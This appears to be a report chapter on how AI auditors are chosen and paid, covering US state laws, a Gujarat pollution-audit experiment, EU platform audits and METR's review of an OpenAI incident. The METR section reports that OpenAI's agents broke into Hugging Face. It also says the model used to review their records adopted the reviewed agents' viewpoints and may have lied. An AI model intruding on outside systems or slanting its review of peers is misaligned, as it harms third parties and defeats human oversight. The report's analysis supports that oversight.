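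A **financial tie** gives the auditor a reason to want the auditee to do well. The auditor might own shares in the auditee, but future fees can matter more. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a frontier developer and expects to keep the client for ten years. If a harsh first report would make the developer switch auditors, that report would cost the auditor $9 million in future fees.

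**Self-review** means checking one's own work. A consultancy that designed a developer's system for logging safety tests would be reluctant to report that the system loses records.

**Job prospects** affect individuals more than firms. A young auditor may see the auditee, which usually pays better, as a future employer.

**Dependence on access** arises when an auditor can examine a system only with the goodwill of the organization being audited. Even a nonprofit that takes no fees can be dependent in this way, because a company it has embarrassed may not invite it back.

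### What the laws forbid

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | No direct or material indirect interest in the employer or vendor during the audit | No financial interest on either side | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Pay tied to results | No specific rule | Banned | No specific rule |
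| Self-review | Banned for anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool | No specific rule | Banned |
| Jobs | No employment relationship during the audit | No specific rule | No job-seeking during the audit; 12-month wait for some former employees |
| Who selects and pays | Employer or vendor | Developer | Auditee |

New York City's 2023 rule defines who counts as an independent auditor. Its bans on financial interests and employment apply only during the audit, so an auditor can go to work for the vendor a week after the audit ends.

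The Illinois General Assembly's act forbids a developer to make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes those results. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". A firm that earned $5 million a year from a developer for other advice would have a financial interest in the ordinary sense, but the developer could argue that the term means only shares and loans. The act doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing compliance with a safety framework it wrote for the developer. The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of the people involved, so readers might learn of these ties.

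California's clauses, which CalMatters reproduces, are the most detailed of the three. An auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. While working on the audit, individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee. The 12-month rule covers former employees who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. For example, a developer's former head of safety testing would have to wait a year before auditing those tests, but a former salesperson would not.

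These clauses don't stop auditors from applying for a job with the auditee as soon as the audit ends. A 2025 version of the bill barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final law dropped this. A waiting period would have made auditing less attractive to model experts, who are scarce and often move between developers and testing organisations. It would also have removed auditors' clearest reason to go easy on a company, which is the prospect of working there soon afterwards.

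Licensed accountants may instead follow their professional code, which addresses many of the same issues but allows some advisory work for an audit client if the client's managers make the decisions.

The EU's AI Act forbids notified bodies to take part in designing or selling high-risk systems or to offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. But the provider may choose any notified body qualified for its type of system, and the provider pays the fee. Canadian departments also choose their own peer reviewers, and Chinese providers can hire their own assessors.

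In nearly all of these regimes, the organisation being audited chooses and pays the outside auditor. The rules exclude the most obviously compromised candidates, but the organisation still chooses among the rest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The system had more safeguards than most AI laws. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

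Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time). Plants in the other group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than it cost to take the measurements.
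3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

When engineers repeated the measurements under the old system, they found that 29% of all the readings they compared were false passes, many of them just under the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, the share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

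Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor still profits from a reputation for leniency, even if someone rechecks a few readings. Random assignment alone fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. They also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

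### From factories to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. The incentive is the same when an employer or AI developer hires its own auditor, but three differences affect how far the remedy applies.

Paying auditors for accuracy makes little sense unless a second person can check their answers. A second person can measure the sulphur dioxide in a chimney's smoke. An impact ratio is even easier to recheck, because the applicant records don't change between visits. Rechecking would have exposed the New York audit that used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. In Illinois, someone could recheck whether a test took place, but two honest auditors might still disagree about whether a missed deadline was material.

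The number of auditors also differs. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, while researchers found that 11 auditors had done all the published New York audits. A state might find only two or three organisations able to audit a frontier developer, so choosing one at random would leave little uncertainty about which would be picked.

Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to act on a truthful report, because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity, but New York doesn't penalise a low impact ratio. More honest audits there would inform applicants and courts, but might not lead anyone to change the tools.

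The experiment therefore provides a stronger case for trying random assignment of auditors in New York than in Illinois. For frontier developers, it is mainly a warning that certificates and limits on repeat work may not keep auditors honest when the company being audited hires them.

### Large accounting firms and platform algorithms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires yearly audits of services that the European Commission has designated for reaching at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will need an auditor too.

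The platform selects and pays its auditor, but the act's conflict rules are in some ways stricter than the American ones. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't do related non-audit work for the platform in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. The firms mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, not whether the platforms had found the right risks.

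The auditors said even less about recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what each user sees next. Under the law, auditors have access to data on these systems and are expected to have the expertise to audit algorithms. Yet *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, in its YouTube report, declined to give any opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". EY explained that algorithms may contain biases and not work as intended, but those risks are a good reason to examine them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn had similar disclaimers.

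In its Facebook audit, EY also used Meta's own definitions of vague legal terms. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, which Meta interpreted as seven or more violations in a year. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. This repeats the weak-framework problem from Illinois, although here the law was supposed to provide the standard. Because auditors and platforms worked out their definitions separately, readers can't compare the audits' results, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability*.

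Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative opinions on its handling of risk. Its auditor, the consultancy FTI, reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and advertising contributed to the risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on this, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. For the second round of audits, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

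Albert thinks X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. Companies also change auditors for innocent reasons, and some EU audit rules require it. But only two of the 19 changed auditors that year, and every other auditor could see that X had replaced FTI.

Auditors had reasons for caution besides wanting to keep a client. Holznagel acknowledges that the detailed EU rules on these audits push auditors towards checking procedures, and that X may simply have complied less than its rivals. Auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. An industry group that includes the large firms advised members to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason, so readers learned least about the duties under investigation.

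A third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long and hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir built an AI search tool to help people read them.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

METR doesn't take payment from the companies it assesses, which removes the most obvious financial tie. But its investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows that other ties remain.

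Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. This was too much for three people to read, so they used OpenAI's own models to search and summarise the records. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) values this at roughly $400,000.

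The free credits probably compromised the investigation less than one might expect from their value, because METR used them up on the work and couldn't keep them as profit. The Illinois ban on financial interests would probably not prohibit them. But METR could not have done the same work in the time available without OpenAI's help, which included raising METR's limit on use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) per minute.

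A bigger problem was that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. The researchers warned that relying on the model could weaken their findings, Perrigo reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026). Using a rival company's model would have avoided the conflict, but OpenAI would have had to allow confidential records onto a competitor's servers. An auditor could avoid both problems by running an open model on its own computers, if the model was good enough.

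OpenAI also helped decide what METR could examine and publish. It set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the cases it marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

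METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on access and good relationships with companies. It said it knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. None of the conflict rules in the American laws directly addresses this pressure. A legal right of access reduces it only if the developer can't replace the auditor the following year.

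### Other ways to choose and pay

If there are ten frontier developers, auditing them would cost about $11 million a year. Each audit would cost $1.06 million, made up of 66 person-weeks of work (the estimate from the previous section) at $10,000 a week and $400,000 of computing.

| Approach | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Little for the draw; up to $2 million a year to recheck a fifth of the work | The auditor drawn may lack the right expertise |
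| Pooled or public funding | About $11 million a year, from developers or taxpayers | Whoever controls the fund can put pressure on auditors |
| Government testers | About $11 million a year, plus recruitment and secure facilities | Politicians can influence the testers or cut their budget |
| Auditor liability | Insurance, which could add half to the cost of an audit | Auditors may avoid firm conclusions |

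**Random assignment** of auditors most directly removes their reward for leniency. A state could reduce the risk of assigning an auditor without the right expertise by drawing only from those that had passed a test for the type of system involved. It could also let the auditee reject an auditor with a specific conflict, such as work for a direct competitor. The auditee could not shop for a lower price, so the state would have to set a fair fee.

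**Pooled funding** separates the auditor's income from any single client. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An equal share of the $11 million would be about 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer with only $500 million in revenue. But pooling isn't enough if developers still choose their auditors, because lenient firms would get more work. If developers ran the fund, they could also collectively punish a critical auditor. A public body should therefore collect the money as a fixed levy and assign the auditors.

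**Government testers** don't need to win clients, and a legislature can give them a right of entry. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong copy of METR's report, suggested that the law require outside investigations after serious incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of American plane crashes. However, a government that wants its AI industry to outpace competitors may not want its own testers to slow that industry down.

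Government agencies can also depend on fees from the companies they oversee. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could choose between federal supervisors that were funded by such fees. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before its loans went bad. Congress later abolished that office. If several agencies could test AI models, developers shouldn't be able to choose which one tests theirs.

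Liability would make auditors pay for careless work. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups have called for auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. If an auditor had a 1% chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit, insurance would cost at least $500,000 a year, about half the cost of the audit. Insurers might not cover a catastrophe at any price.

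The European platform audits are the best argument against broad liability for auditors, because fear of liability helped persuade them to give no opinion where it mattered most. A narrower law would work better. It could punish auditors who invent evidence or claim to have done tests they skipped, protect those whose reasonable judgements later prove wrong, and let auditors withhold a conclusion only when they lack the evidence to reach one.

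New York could try random assignment soonest, because its audits are simple, numerous and easy to recheck. For frontier developers, a public body could appoint the auditor for three years and pay it from a levy. That would suit a small pool of auditors and prevent a developer from dropping one after a single bad report.

If the audited company chooses its own auditor, a law could at least require it to explain any change of auditor. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must announce such a change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the departing auditor. A similar rule for AI developers would cost almost nothing and would make it harder for them to quietly replace a critical auditor.
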